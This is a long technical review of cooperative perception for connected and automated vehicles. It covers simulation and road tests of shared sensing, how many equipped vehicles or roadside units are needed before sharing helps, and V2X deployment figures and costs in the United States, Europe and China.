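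Choosing the right objects to send mattered as much as sharing at all. Qiu and colleagues also tested a version of AutoCast that sent objects in turn, regardless of importance, over the same simulated radio. Across light and heavy traffic, about 60% of its runs ended safely, compared with about 25% for the vehicle alone. The full AutoCast was safe in every run with up to 20 vehicles nearby, and with 40 it had a few near misses but no crashes. EMP, an earlier system that sends whole sections of the point cloud through a roadside server, was also safe in only about 60% of runs, even with seven times the radio capacity. It often failed to send the section that contained the hidden vehicle.

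*COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) removes the list of objects. Each neighbouring car reduces its LiDAR scan to 128 points, each with a position and 128 learned features. The ego vehicle merges the messages from up to three neighbours, and its network directly sets the throttle, brake and steering. The network learns to copy an expert program that knows where every vehicle is. It outputs no boxes, so it has no AP, and its training favours only information that helps with driving. Sharing improved the average success rate by 40% over driving on the ego vehicle's sensors alone.

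The communication assumptions were realistic in some ways. Cui and colleagues drove cars with real radios and measured 7.2 megabits per second over C-V2X, with under 5% of packets lost. AutoCast's simulation used the same capacity and modelled lost messages. However, the *CooperScene* tests measured only 1.6 megabits per second, while Coopernaut would need 5.4 to receive ten messages a second from one neighbour, if each number takes four bytes. Coopernaut and AutoCast also assume that every connected vehicle knows its position accurately, so these results leave out the pose errors that can make sharing harmful.

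A more serious problem is the baseline, a vehicle that uses only its own sensors. AutoCast's planner doesn't estimate what a hidden area might contain, so this vehicle can pull out past a truck without knowing whether the oncoming lane is clear. It even did slightly better with 40 vehicles nearby than in lighter traffic, because the crowded road forced everyone to slow down. Sharing would probably have a smaller advantage over a vehicle that slowed down without traffic forcing it to.

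### CoDriving and the V2Xverse routes

In *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested sharing on longer and more varied drives. Their simulation platform, V2Xverse, has 67 test routes, averaging 412 m, and 24 types of scenario. Only some of the scenarios are designed around an occlusion, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or a cyclist appearing from behind a building. The researchers also switched off the traffic lights and added large vehicles, roadside obstacles and pedestrians who ignore the traffic, so the routes are much more dangerous than ordinary streets.

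Their system, CoDriving, first plans a path using only the car's own sensors. It then asks a roadside unit for features near that path. Each patch of ground gets a request value of

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is its distance from the nearest point on the planned path and σ sets how quickly the value falls. If σ were 5 m, a patch on the path would have a value of 1, a patch 5 m away 0.61 and a patch 15 m away 0.01. The roadside unit multiplies this by its own confidence that the patch contains an object, and sends the patches with the highest results.

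This puts the limited capacity where a missed object is most likely to cause a crash. One weakness is that the request value depends on distance from the path rather than time to reach it. A car approaching from the side at 14 m/s is still 28 m away two seconds before it reaches the path, so its request value would be close to zero. The tests provide little evidence about this problem because the detection area extended only 12 m to each side and 36 m ahead.

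The table gives LiDAR results, with AP measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and collisions counted per kilometre. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the driving score by 0.5, and hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. TCP is a separate single-vehicle system that had the best driving score of the five Liu and colleagues tested. The expert is a program with perfect information about the simulated traffic.

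| System | Vehicle AP | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian AP | Pedestrian collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDriving without sharing | 84 | 1.71 | 24 | 2.99 | 33.8 |
| Late fusion | 86 | 1.30 | 27 | 2.07 | 52.4 |
| F-Cooper | 82 | 1.70 | 33 | 2.59 | 44.0 |
| V2X-ViT | 91 | 4.05 | 12 | 2.61 | 39.4 |
| CoDriving | 91 | 0.47 | 35 | 0.73 | 77.2 |
| TCP, single vehicle | – | 0.39 | – | 1.57 | 47.5 |
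| Expert | – | 0.16 | – | 1.40 | 82.6 |

V2X-ViT is the clearest example of better detection without safer driving. It raised vehicle AP from 84 to 91, but the car hit other vehicles more than twice as often. CoDriving had the same vehicle AP as V2X-ViT but about a ninth as many vehicle collisions. V2X-ViT also halved pedestrian AP, yet pedestrian collisions fell slightly.

V2X-ViT's poor driving result has several possible explanations. The car using it drove 21% faster on average than the car without sharing. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate path planner for each detection system, so some of the differences may come from the planners. A second vehicle could share data in the AP test, but only a roadside unit could in the driving test. The poor result may not apply to other driving systems, since V2X-ViT had the best fault-free driving score in the CARLA tests by Guo and colleagues.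 They also linked misplaced boxes to traffic violations.

Comparing sensors shows the same mismatch between detection and driving gains. With cameras, sharing through CoDriving raised mAP at a threshold of 0.3 from 45 to 62, but the driving score rose only from 38.9 to 45.1. With LiDAR, mAP rose less, from 57 to 68, but the driving score more than doubled.

Some of CoDriving's advantage probably doesn't come from seeing hidden road users. Collisions with fixed objects also fell, from 1.87 per kilometre to 0.04. Shared sensing might reduce these by preventing some sudden swerves, but better path planning seems a more likely explanation for such a large drop.

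Liu and colleagues emphasise that CoDriving had 54% fewer pedestrian collisions than TCP, a single-vehicle system. That is a fairer comparison than the 76% reduction relative to their own system without sharing. TCP hit other vehicles slightly less often than CoDriving did. TCP's driving score is low mainly because it drove cautiously, ran out of time and completed only 62% of the average route.

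Even the expert, which had perfect information about the traffic, hit 1.40 pedestrians per kilometre, almost twice as many as CoDriving. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. Because the rates are so extreme, the results are useful for comparing systems under stress but not for predicting how many crashes shared sensing would prevent on real streets.

The test conditions also made sharing unusually helpful because the simulator always kept a roadside unit near the car, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues added delays and pose errors. With typical pose errors of 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees, CoDriving's driving score was still 47% higher than without sharing, which implies that the errors lowered it from 77 to about 50. When data arrived 600 ms late, CoDriving still beat driving without sharing, but the other sharing methods no longer did.

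Coopernaut completed an average of only 12% of each of these routes and had a driving score of 8.4. Liu and colleagues attribute these poor results to overfitting, meaning it had learned its training situations too closely. Cui and colleagues had trained a separate model for each of their three scenarios. Success in a few staged situations may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system drives elsewhere.

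### Boxes placed too far away

The safety-weighted version of IoU that Liao and colleagues applied to the TUMTraf V2X data penalises boxes placed too far from the ego vehicle. The weight at each point of an object is

(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 2, a 4 m long car centred 10 m ahead has a weight of 1.56 at its near end and 0.69 at its far end. Missing part of the near end therefore lowers a box's score more than twice as much as missing the same amount at the far end. At 50 m, the weights are 1.09 and 0.92, so the weighting matters mainly for nearby objects.

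The table shows how many points of mAP sharing added under each measure.

| Sensors | Gain with ordinary IoU | Gain with the safety-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| LiDAR | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Sharing still helped with every type of sensor. Liao and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difference in perspective between the roadside sensors and the car. They suggest training the cooperative detector with the same weighting to correct this, but haven't tested it yet.

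These scores cover only objects that the car can at least partly see, so they leave out the pedestrian behind the van. Placing that pedestrian's box half a metre too far away is still much better than not detecting the pedestrian at all.

### The Morgan State demonstration

The simplest physical evidence comes from Morgan State University and the University of Maryland. In *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Taherpour and colleagues (2025) drove an automated car towards a mock crosswalk on a straight stretch of road about 30 m long. Large boxes beside the crosswalk hid a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. A camera on a pole could see behind the boxes, and a computer at the pole's base detected the dummy and sent its position to the car by radio.

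They describe three cases:

1. The dummy was in plain view. The car stopped using only its own sensors.
2. The boxes hid the dummy until it moved into the road. The car received the roadside warning, began to slow down early and stopped in time.
3. The layout was the same, but the researchers had switched off sharing. The car detected the dummy too late and hit it.

The contrast between the second and third cases is good evidence that the whole system can work, from the roadside camera to the brakes of a real car. It also isolates the effect of shared sensing, since the warning came from a camera and the dummy didn't have to broadcast anything.

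Yang and colleagues don't report the car's speed, the number of runs or how long before the dummy appeared the car received the warning, so the system's reliability is unknown. The short road suggests a low speed, because stopping from 50 km/h would take 21 m under the assumptions used earlier. They also didn't test a car that slowed down beside the boxes as a precaution, which might have stopped without shared data.

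The researchers' separate detection tests suggest that the roadside camera would sometimes miss pedestrians or detect ones who aren't there. A camera alone found 84% of pedestrians, and 10% of its pedestrian detections were false. Adding LiDAR improved these figures to 90% and 7%. A roadside unit gets many chances to detect someone approaching the road, so it should miss fewer people than the 84% figure implies. But each false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily, and the researchers haven't measured how often that would happen.

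The proposed future tests would include ten runs each in daylight, at dusk and at night. That would be a large improvement, but even 30 successful stops in 30 runs would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

### CooperDrive on real cars

In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between two Toyota Sienna minivans. Each had a LiDAR, a positioning system and a prototype radio, and sent the other its position and a list of the objects it had detected. This form of late fusion needed only 90 kilobits per second. The delay from sensing to a new driving plan averaged 89 ms, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.2 m.

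The planner was the same with and without sharing. The tests covered left and right turns at ordinary junctions and T-junctions, and a crossing with poor visibility. In one left turn, the ego vehicle's own sensors didn't detect a car coming from the left until it entered the area where their paths crossed. With sharing, the other minivan reported that car from the start, and the ego vehicle planned to stop before reaching that area.

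There were no actual collisions, so Qu and colleagues measured how close the car came to one. These are the overall results:

| Measure | Alone | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to a predicted collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Distance to the area of conflict | 2.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |

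All four improved, and the extra 4.6 seconds would be valuable in a dangerous situation. But these situations don't seem to have been very dangerous. Even without sharing, the car needed to brake at only 0.31 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² in an emergency stop.

Qu and colleagues report neither the speeds nor the number of runs, but the table allows a rough estimate of the speeds. The braking a car needs to avoid hitting a stationary object is its speed divided by twice the time to collision. A time of 2.05 s and braking of 0.31 m/s² would therefore mean a closing speed of about 1.3 m/s, roughly walking pace. The estimate is rough because the two figures may not describe the same moment and the other vehicles were moving. Still, the results may not apply at normal road speeds.

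The study also doesn't isolate the effect of shared sensing. In one test, the minivan sending the data was itself hidden in the ego vehicle's blind spot, with another vehicle behind it. The ego vehicle could have avoided the minivan using only the position it broadcast, and needed the minivan's sensor data only to detect the vehicle behind it.

### Evidence from ordinary traffic

These two physical tests show that shared data can change what a real car does. Neither measured crashes or near misses in ordinary traffic, so we can't estimate from them how many crashes shared data prevents.

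A field trial would also have to separate the effect of shared sensing from that of a simpler technology, in which connected vehicles broadcast their own position and speed. A receiver can use these broadcasts to warn of a hidden vehicle without shared sensor data. If connected vehicles crashed less often than others, the broadcasts might explain the whole difference. Shared sensing adds information only about road users who don't broadcast, such as most pedestrians and cyclists and any vehicle without a radio. A trial could measure that extra benefit by comparing vehicles that only broadcast their position and speed with vehicles that also share what they detect.

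Without such a trial, Liao and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on crashes from detection scores. They start with a busy junction that has 1.5 collisions per million vehicles, or 10.95 a year with 20,000 vehicles a day. They assume that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48. They then estimate how much further cooperative perception would reduce it:

reduction = 0.8 × (σ of collisions / σ of detection scores) × gain in detection score

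Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. The calculation uses a σ of √5.48 = 2.34 for collisions and 5 points for detection scores, along with the 7.5-point gain from the safety-weighted test. There would be 2.81 fewer collisions a year, leaving 2.67, a further reduction of 51%.

The estimate has more serious problems than the strong assumptions Liao and colleagues acknowledge. The 2.34 describes random variation from year to year at one junction, not how collision rates differ between better and worse detectors. The result also changes with the unit of time. At 5.48 collisions a year, the junction has 0.46 a month, but by the same formula, sharing would prevent 0.81 a month, which is more than occur. The 51% figure therefore shouldn't be used to justify buying roadside equipment.

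Measuring the effect directly would take a lot of data. In the American survey of intersection crashes described earlier, turning with an obstructed view was the critical reason for 7.8%. If sharing prevented all of these crashes and no others, a junction with 10.95 collisions a year would have 0.85 fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 230 junction-years of data with sharing and as many without, such as 115 junctions of each kind for two years. It would need more if only some vehicles could receive the shared data.

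Near misses are much more common than crashes, so counting them could show sooner whether better detection prevents collisions. Morgan State already records them on a 1.5-mile (2.4 km) stretch of road in Baltimore, using roadside LiDAR and cameras. It measures the time gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, such as a car passing one second after a pedestrian steps out of its path. Yang and colleagues propose installing their warning system there and checking whether very short gaps become less common. This test would work only if enough cars on the road could receive the warnings, and fewer near misses would still be indirect evidence of fewer crashes.

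## How many vehicles and intersections must be equipped before it helps?

A car benefits from shared detections only if it can receive them and a vehicle or roadside unit with a useful view can send them. When vehicles share detections directly, both conditions depend on the penetration rate, which is the fraction of vehicles on the road that have the equipment. A roadside unit can replace the sending vehicle, but only at the site where it is installed.

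### Why the first equipped vehicles gain so little

Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van from an approaching driver, and k other vehicles have a clear view of the pedestrian. A share p of all vehicles is equipped, at random. Each of the k vehicles lacks equipment with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one can therefore send a warning with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The approaching vehicle also has to be equipped, which has probability p, so the chance that a random driver gets a warning is

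p × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

With three vehicles in a position to see the pedestrian, the chances are:

| Share of vehicles equipped | Chance for an equipped driver | Chance for a random driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17% | 1% |
| 25% | 58% | 14% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 75% | 98% | 74% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 90% |

When p is small, the formula is close to kp², so doubling the number of equipped vehicles roughly quadruples the number of drivers who get a warning, but that number starts near zero. Having more vehicles that can see the pedestrian doesn't help much either. With ten such vehicles instead of three, a random driver's chance of getting a warning at 6% penetration is still under 3%, and it can never exceed p.

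The 6% row is probably optimistic for today's roads. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* cites a measurement by Kandiboina and colleagues in which connected vehicles averaged about 6% of traffic on a large real corridor. A vehicle can be connected without sharing what its sensors detect, so the percentage of vehicles that share detections is likely lower.

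The formula also assumes that every equipped vehicle detects all the hidden road users in its view. If each vehicle detects only two-thirds of them, roughly what the best method in the UMC simulations achieved, a random driver's chance at 25% penetration falls from 14% to 11%.

Clustering the equipped vehicles, by contrast, raises the chance. Suppose the 6% of vehicles that are equipped are all in one-fifth of a city's districts, where they make up 30% of traffic. A random driver's chance, averaged over the whole city, rises from 1% to about 4%. This favours equipping fleets that work in the same area, such as buses or robotaxis, before private cars across a country.

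### What recorded traffic adds

The formula requires an assumed number of witnesses. In their study of occlusion risk, Wang and colleagues instead used recorded traffic, where the vehicles' positions determined which ones could see which others. They took 20 minutes of drone recordings from an intersection in each of four Chinese cities (Tianjin, Changchun, Chongqing and Xi'an). They added four 20-second scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset: a T-junction, a road with several forks, a merging lane and an ordinary road.

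For every tenth of a second, they worked out which road users were hidden from each other and gave each hidden pair a risk value between 0 and 1:

P = cΔv / d², capped at 1

Here Δv is the pair's relative speed, d is the distance between them, and c is a coefficient that is highest when the two could occupy the same space within 0.6 seconds and very low when one of them is parked. With c = 3, the highest value in the study's baseline settings, two road users 20 m apart with a relative speed of 10 m/s have a risk value of 0.075. At 10 m, the value would be 0.3.

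They then added up the risk over each continuous period in which the pair was hidden. One second at a risk of 0.075 gives 75 milliseconds, the same as 75 milliseconds at the maximum risk. A road user's Risk of Tracking Loss is the highest total from any one of these periods with any other road user. Scores above 200 milliseconds count as high risk. A long spell in a lorry's blind spot can therefore score as badly as a brief but very close encounter.

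Wang and colleagues simulated sharing by picking connected vehicles at random and letting them exchange everything they could see. They averaged the worst tenth of scores in each scene and compared this with the same average at zero penetration. The table shows the remaining risk and the simple formula's prediction.

| Penetration rate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 sets of results | 85–93% | 65–82% | 35–64% | 16–42% | 0–25% |
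| Tianjin, vehicles and vulnerable road users | 91% | 75% | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| Changchun, vehicles only | 92% | 82% | 64% | 42% | 1% |
| Merging lane, vehicles only | 88% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 25% |
| Formula with three witnesses | 86% | 56% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Raising the penetration rate from 0% to 50% removed only 18% to 35% of the risk. Wang and colleagues conclude that a substantial benefit requires a rate of 75% to 90%, and a higher one where traffic is as dense as in Changchun.

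Part of this slow progress arises because they score each cyclist's risk by the worst encounter. Suppose a cyclist passes through the blind spots of five cars, each equally dangerous. At 90% penetration, the chance that all five are equipped is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, so 41% of such cyclists still meet at least one driver who gets no warning. Their worst encounter is as dangerous as before, so their score doesn't fall, even though sharing has removed most of the dangerous encounters. The number of crashes would probably fall sooner than these scores.

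Other assumptions make sharing look better than it would be in practice. Every vehicle in this test has all-round sensors that detect everything in view up to 75 m away. Messages pass from car to car without delay over links of up to 200 m. A road user whom the driver can see counts as no risk. The scores also haven't been checked against crash records, so a 50% lower score doesn't mean half as many crashes.

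### The risk left when every vehicle is connected

Equipping every vehicle removes nearly all the risk in most scenes, but 25% remains in the merging lane and 5% on the ordinary road. Wang and colleagues explain that the road's layout or a lasting obstruction hid some vehicles there from every other road user, so there was no detection to share.

This explanation is correct for a pedestrian whom nobody can see, but it is odd for these two scenes, which include only vehicles. At 100% penetration, the hidden vehicle also has a radio and would broadcast its position, which a standard collective perception message includes. The simulation seems to leave this out.

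The model also treats all ground outside the road as a solid obstacle, so a strip of grass between a slip road and a motorway would block the view as completely as a wall. Since the scene lasts only 20 seconds, a few vehicles could account for most of the remaining risk. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk that would remain at a real merge, though some pedestrians and cyclists would still be hidden from everyone.

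### Letting other vehicles receive warnings

Wang and colleagues propose a way for shared sensing to help while few vehicles are connected. Those vehicles would broadcast what they detect, and all other vehicles would receive the warnings without sending anything. A robotaxi could then warn the human driver behind it about a pedestrian whom only the robotaxi can see.

In terms of the formula, this separates the share of vehicles that send, p, from the share that receive, r. The chance of a warning becomes

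r × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

When 25% of vehicles can send detections (p = 25%) and three vehicles are in a position to see a hidden object, a random driver's chance of receiving a detection of it depends on how many vehicles can receive. The chance is 14% if only the sending vehicles can receive, 29% if half of all vehicles can, and 58% if all of them can.

The simulated benefit is even larger. The table gives the average of the worst tenth of scores, in milliseconds, for vehicles in Tianjin.

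| Share of vehicles that send | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only senders receive | 124 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 16 |
| All vehicles receive | 124 | 18 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

When a quarter of vehicles send data, the proposal removes 85% of the risk, compared with 17% under ordinary sharing. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with nine other settings for the risk coefficients, safety margin and prediction time. Each time, 25% penetration with universal reception outperformed 75% penetration without it, and in the merging lane it also outperformed 90%.

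The direction of this result is convincing because it follows from removing one factor of p, but its size is less convincing. In this test, vehicles that don't send have only a 120-degree view ahead, while senders see all around. Many of the dangers in the starting score are therefore beside or behind the vehicle, not occluded. When all vehicles had all-round sensors, most scores were under 50 milliseconds, whereas scores with the 120-degree view reached 700 milliseconds. Mirrors or a few extra cameras could provide some of the risk reduction that the study attributes to received warnings.

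Wang and colleagues call the receiving vehicles "non-connected", but each would still need a receiver, accurate positioning and a way to alert the driver. Almost no existing cars have all three set up for shared detections. The proposal reduces the number of expensive sensors needed much more than the number of vehicles that need new equipment.

It also assumes that every warning works. Human drivers react more slowly than the automated car in the earlier examples. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, a driver at 50 km/h needs about 35 m to stop instead of 21 m, so the warning has to arrive a second earlier. Drivers may also start to ignore warnings if they are often warned about people who were never going to step into the road. Wang and colleagues leave alert design, delays and lost messages to future work.

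### Two German studies that seem to disagree

*Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (Wolff and Xhoxhi, 2024) gives a much more hopeful figure for when few vehicles are equipped. It uses drone recordings of two intersections in Aachen, Germany, and reports that equipping 25% of vehicles cuts the occlusion risk to pedestrians and cyclists by at least 40%.

Their measure first finds the pairs that matter. Each vehicle has a wedge-shaped danger area ahead of it, as long as the distance it needs to stop comfortably. Each pedestrian or cyclist has a circle that covers one second of movement. A pair counts when the two areas overlap, and the risk in a frame is

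risk = (counted pairs in which the person is hidden) / (all counted pairs)

At 25% penetration, the upper end of the normal range in the paper's box plots fell from 14 to 1.75 at the first intersection and from 5 to 3 at the second. The paper gives no unit, but a ratio can't exceed 1, so these may be percentages. The fall of "at least 40%" describes the frames or vehicles with unusually high risk, not the average driver. At 25% penetration, three-quarters of drivers receive no shared data, so if equipment is spread at random, the average risk over all drivers can fall by at most about 25%.

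Parked cars explain some of the large improvement at the first intersection. They line the road there and cause many of the occlusions, but in the simulation some of them also join the network as penetration rises. A parked car is well placed to detect a pedestrian stepping out beside it. To do so, it would have to keep its sensors, computer and radio running while parked, which would drain the battery.

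In the same study, Wolff and Xhoxhi recorded the longest time for which vehicles lost track of each pedestrian or cyclist, and this measure improved more slowly. Without sharing, it reached about 8 seconds at one intersection and 4 seconds at the other. Even when all vehicles were equipped, they still lost track of a tenth of the people at the second intersection for up to 2.7 seconds. The simulation assumed perfect radio transmission, so lost messages would lengthen these gaps.

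The same two researchers found no benefit at all from 25% penetration when they measured risk differently. Xhoxhi and Wolff (2024), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety*, used almost ten hours of recordings from four German intersections. They looked at the moment when a vehicle first becomes aware of someone whose path could cross its own, and converted the time left before a possible collision, t, into a risk factor:

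risk factor = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5(t − 2.5)))

A time of 1 second gives a risk factor of 0.90, 2 seconds gives 0.68 and 4 seconds gives 0.10. The median risk factor was 0.61 without sharing, no better when 25% of vehicles were equipped, and 0.34 when all were. By the formula, medians of 0.61 and 0.34 correspond to 2.2 and 2.9 seconds, so full adoption gives about 0.7 seconds more warning in a typical risky encounter. That would be enough to prevent many collisions, but a fully equipped fleet won't exist for decades.

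Xhoxhi and Wolff attribute the lack of benefit at 25% to light traffic. On average, only about 15 road users were present at once, including pedestrians and cyclists, so there was often at most one equipped vehicle nearby. The vehicles also needed little help most of the time, since the median vehicle already detected about 96% of the pedestrians and cyclists within 25 m without sharing.

This second study is probably the better guide to early adoption, because it measures how much time a vehicle has to react and uses more data. Its result also agrees with the formula, which gives a very small chance of a warning when there are few witnesses. With one witness and 25% penetration, a random driver gets a warning 6% of the time.

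### What a roadside unit changes

A roadside unit with its own sensors is always present at its junction. If it detects a share q of the hidden road users there, the first equipped vehicle to arrive has a chance q of getting a warning, even if no other vehicle is equipped. If a share p of vehicles is equipped, a random driver's chance of getting a warning is pq, which grows in proportion to p rather than p².

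Suppose q is 70%, about the share of missed pedestrians and cyclists that became visible with the eight units at the Waterloo roundabout. At 6% penetration, an equipped driver has a 70% chance of a warning from the roadside unit alone, compared with 17% from other vehicles. Unequipped drivers still get no warning, so a random driver's chance is only 4% from the unit and 1% from other vehicles.

The disadvantage of roadside units is their limited coverage. If one junction in 100 has a unit, an equipped driver who meets hidden pedestrians at random junctions gets a roadside warning about only 0.7% of them. Equipped drivers would benefit far more, on average, from 6% of vehicles sharing their detections. Authorities can raise the chance of a roadside warning by installing units at dangerous junctions. If the chosen 1% of junctions accounted for 10% of the dangerous encounters, the chance would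 rise to 7%.

Many pedestrians are also hit between junctions. Wolff and Xhoxhi cite an analysis of accident black spots that found pedestrian accidents typically happen on straight roads, often when someone crosses at an arbitrary point. A roadside unit at the next junction may be too far away or have its view blocked by the same parked cars. Passing vehicles could cover such places without new construction, so vehicles and roadside units are useful in different situations. But an ordinary car will often have neither an equipped vehicle nor a roadside unit nearby, since even the test car in V2X-Real had none in 27% of validation frames.

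The most practical early project equips a fleet with fixed routes and a few well-chosen junctions along them. If a bus company equips 50 buses and the city equips the ten worst junctions on their routes, every bus benefits at those junctions from the first day, whereas 50 equipped private cars spread across the city might seldom pass those junctions.

### Deployment in the United States

American deployment has roughly followed this pattern, with many more roadside units than equipped vehicles. USDOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025) gave initial, unverified totals of 4,366 roadside units in operation and 6,449 planned, compared with 1,465 onboard units in vehicles in operation and 1,045 planned. A later estimate, which included some verified data, put the totals at 11,308 roadside units and 2,359 onboard units, apparently including planned ones.

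The country has roughly 300 million registered vehicles, so 1,465 onboard units would equip about one vehicle in 200,000. The count may miss some vehicles with factory-fitted radios, but even with a hundred times as many units, the penetration rate would be below 0.1%. At such rates, V2V sharing gives almost no benefit outside the few places where equipped fleets are concentrated.

A paper by the telecoms company Verizon gives the number of signalised intersections as 330,000. Operating roadside units would cover 1.3% of them if each unit stood at a different intersection. These figures are from spring 2025, and the current total is probably higher. USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) announced the first version of a national deployment map, but the department was still collecting and checking the map's data.

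USDOT's 2024 national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, sets a target for 2028 that covers the country's 75 biggest metropolitan areas, where one in four signalised intersections should have V2X by then. The goal for 2031 is 40% of the country's intersections, according to Highways News' *US DoT issues V2X deployment roadmap*. If that means signalised intersections, it would be 132,000, about 30 times the number of V2X units in operation in 2025.

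Some existing units also need conversion. In December 2026, the communications regulator is due to remove all units that use the older DSRC radio from operators' licences. Operators who want to continue must register C-V2X equipment instead.

### Few units share what they detect

A roadside unit in USDOT's national totals may be only a radio connected to a traffic light. Such a unit can transmit when the light will turn red, but it can't detect a pedestrian behind a van. The totals don't show how many units have sensors or share detected objects.

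Existing uses appear to mainly involve signal timing. The most common is a warning to drivers who are about to run a red light. Others include priority at signals for buses and emergency vehicles, speed advice for catching a green light, and road-weather data. Only one of the top six, a warning about pedestrians in a signalised crossing, involves road users the driver might not see, and some of these systems could rely on the crossing's push button.

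Plans for the federal V2X Accelerator, a programme at three sites, give more detail:

| Site | Roadside units | Onboard units | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 1,100 | 275–300 | $24.0 million |
| Utah, with Colorado and Wyoming | 2,437 | 215 | $29.0 million |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 750, of which 100 are virtual | 400 | $27.5 million |

The Utah plan includes only 20 pedestrian detection systems, fewer than one for every 100 roadside units. Its onboard units go mainly to buses, snowploughs and emergency vehicles. The Texas plan also puts 75 to 100 of its units on bicycles, which would broadcast their own positions, so no sensor would have to detect them.

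By September 2026, Texas and Utah had completed the demonstrations required for the next phase of funding, and Arizona's was due later that year, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026). Both completed demonstrations included protection for vulnerable road users, red-light warnings, and priority for emergency vehicles. In Texas, the system kept detecting vulnerable road users in rain so heavy that drivers could barely see the traffic lights, but USDOT reports no detection rates or false-alarm counts.

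Cars from major manufacturers took part in both demonstrations, which shows that the roadside units can communicate with factory-integrated equipment. Those cars still make limited use of the data. In May, Utah's transport department demonstrated a GM vehicle with two features that don't need shared object detection. One warned drivers who approached a red light too fast, and the other suggested a speed for reaching the next green light (UDOT, 2026).

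### What the equipment costs

The radio is a fairly small part of the cost of an equipped junction. USDOT's cost database (2025) lists a roadside unit at $900 to $5,250, plus $1,000 to $8,000 for configuration, integration and testing. A separate entry (USDOT, 2025) lists security certificates and management at $80 to $240 a month. A new fibre connection costs $20,000 or more, while a cellular one costs $1,000 to $1,500 plus monthly data charges.

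Detecting pedestrians adds to the cost. An earlier database entry by USDOT (2023) lists a pedestrian collision warning system at one Maryland intersection at $84,000, including a year of maintenance. At that price, equipping 132,000 intersections would cost about $11 billion. The 2024 plan reported roughly $200 million in active federal grant projects, enough for about 2,400 intersections. Large orders should cost less per intersection, since single-site pilots are usually expensive, but large or complicated intersections may need several sensors.

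Equipping vehicles costs less per unit than equipping intersections but far more in total. One of the database entries lists an onboard unit at $2,000 to $3,000 with integration, and the other lists it at up to $5,000, plus about $2,000 for installation and testing. Even at $2,000 each, fitting a quarter of American vehicles would cost about $150 billion and give a random driver a 14% chance of a warning in the three-witness example. Factory-fitted radios in new cars should be much cheaper, and the cars most useful as senders already carry sensors for automated driving. But fleets turn over slowly, and each buyer pays for equipment whose value depends on others buying it too.

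### Europe and China

Europe has a finished standard for sharing detected objects, ETSI's collective perception message, but there seems to be no official count of the European vehicles or junctions that send it. A 2024 study by Wolff and Xhoxhi still described such services as expected on the market soon. Totals for roadside units or connected cars wouldn't show how many share detected objects, because the equipment may broadcast only signal timing, hazard warnings or a vehicle's own position.

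There also seem to be no official figures for China that separate units sharing detected objects from other roadside equipment. The most recent description comes from a weaker source, the Sina car blog post *车能"透视"盲区，路侧设备值得建吗* (凯德印象, 2026), and covers a system that Sony exhibited in Shanghai in November 2026. Roadside equipment recognises pedestrians and cyclists in hidden areas and sends a compact description to the vehicle, which redraws them on a screen. The system has passed joint tests with a communication unit for Chinese commercial vehicles, but it is still being demonstrated and promoted.

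BYD, Xiaomi and Dongfeng supplied cars for tests of sensing shared between vehicles, roads and cloud computers in October 2026. 凯德印象 points out that the tests don't mean the models on sale have the same functions, or that cars from one city would work with the roadside equipment in another. Supporters argue that one unit at a complicated junction can serve many vehicles. Critics ask who will pay to build and maintain the units, since drivers lose the benefit when they leave the pilot area.
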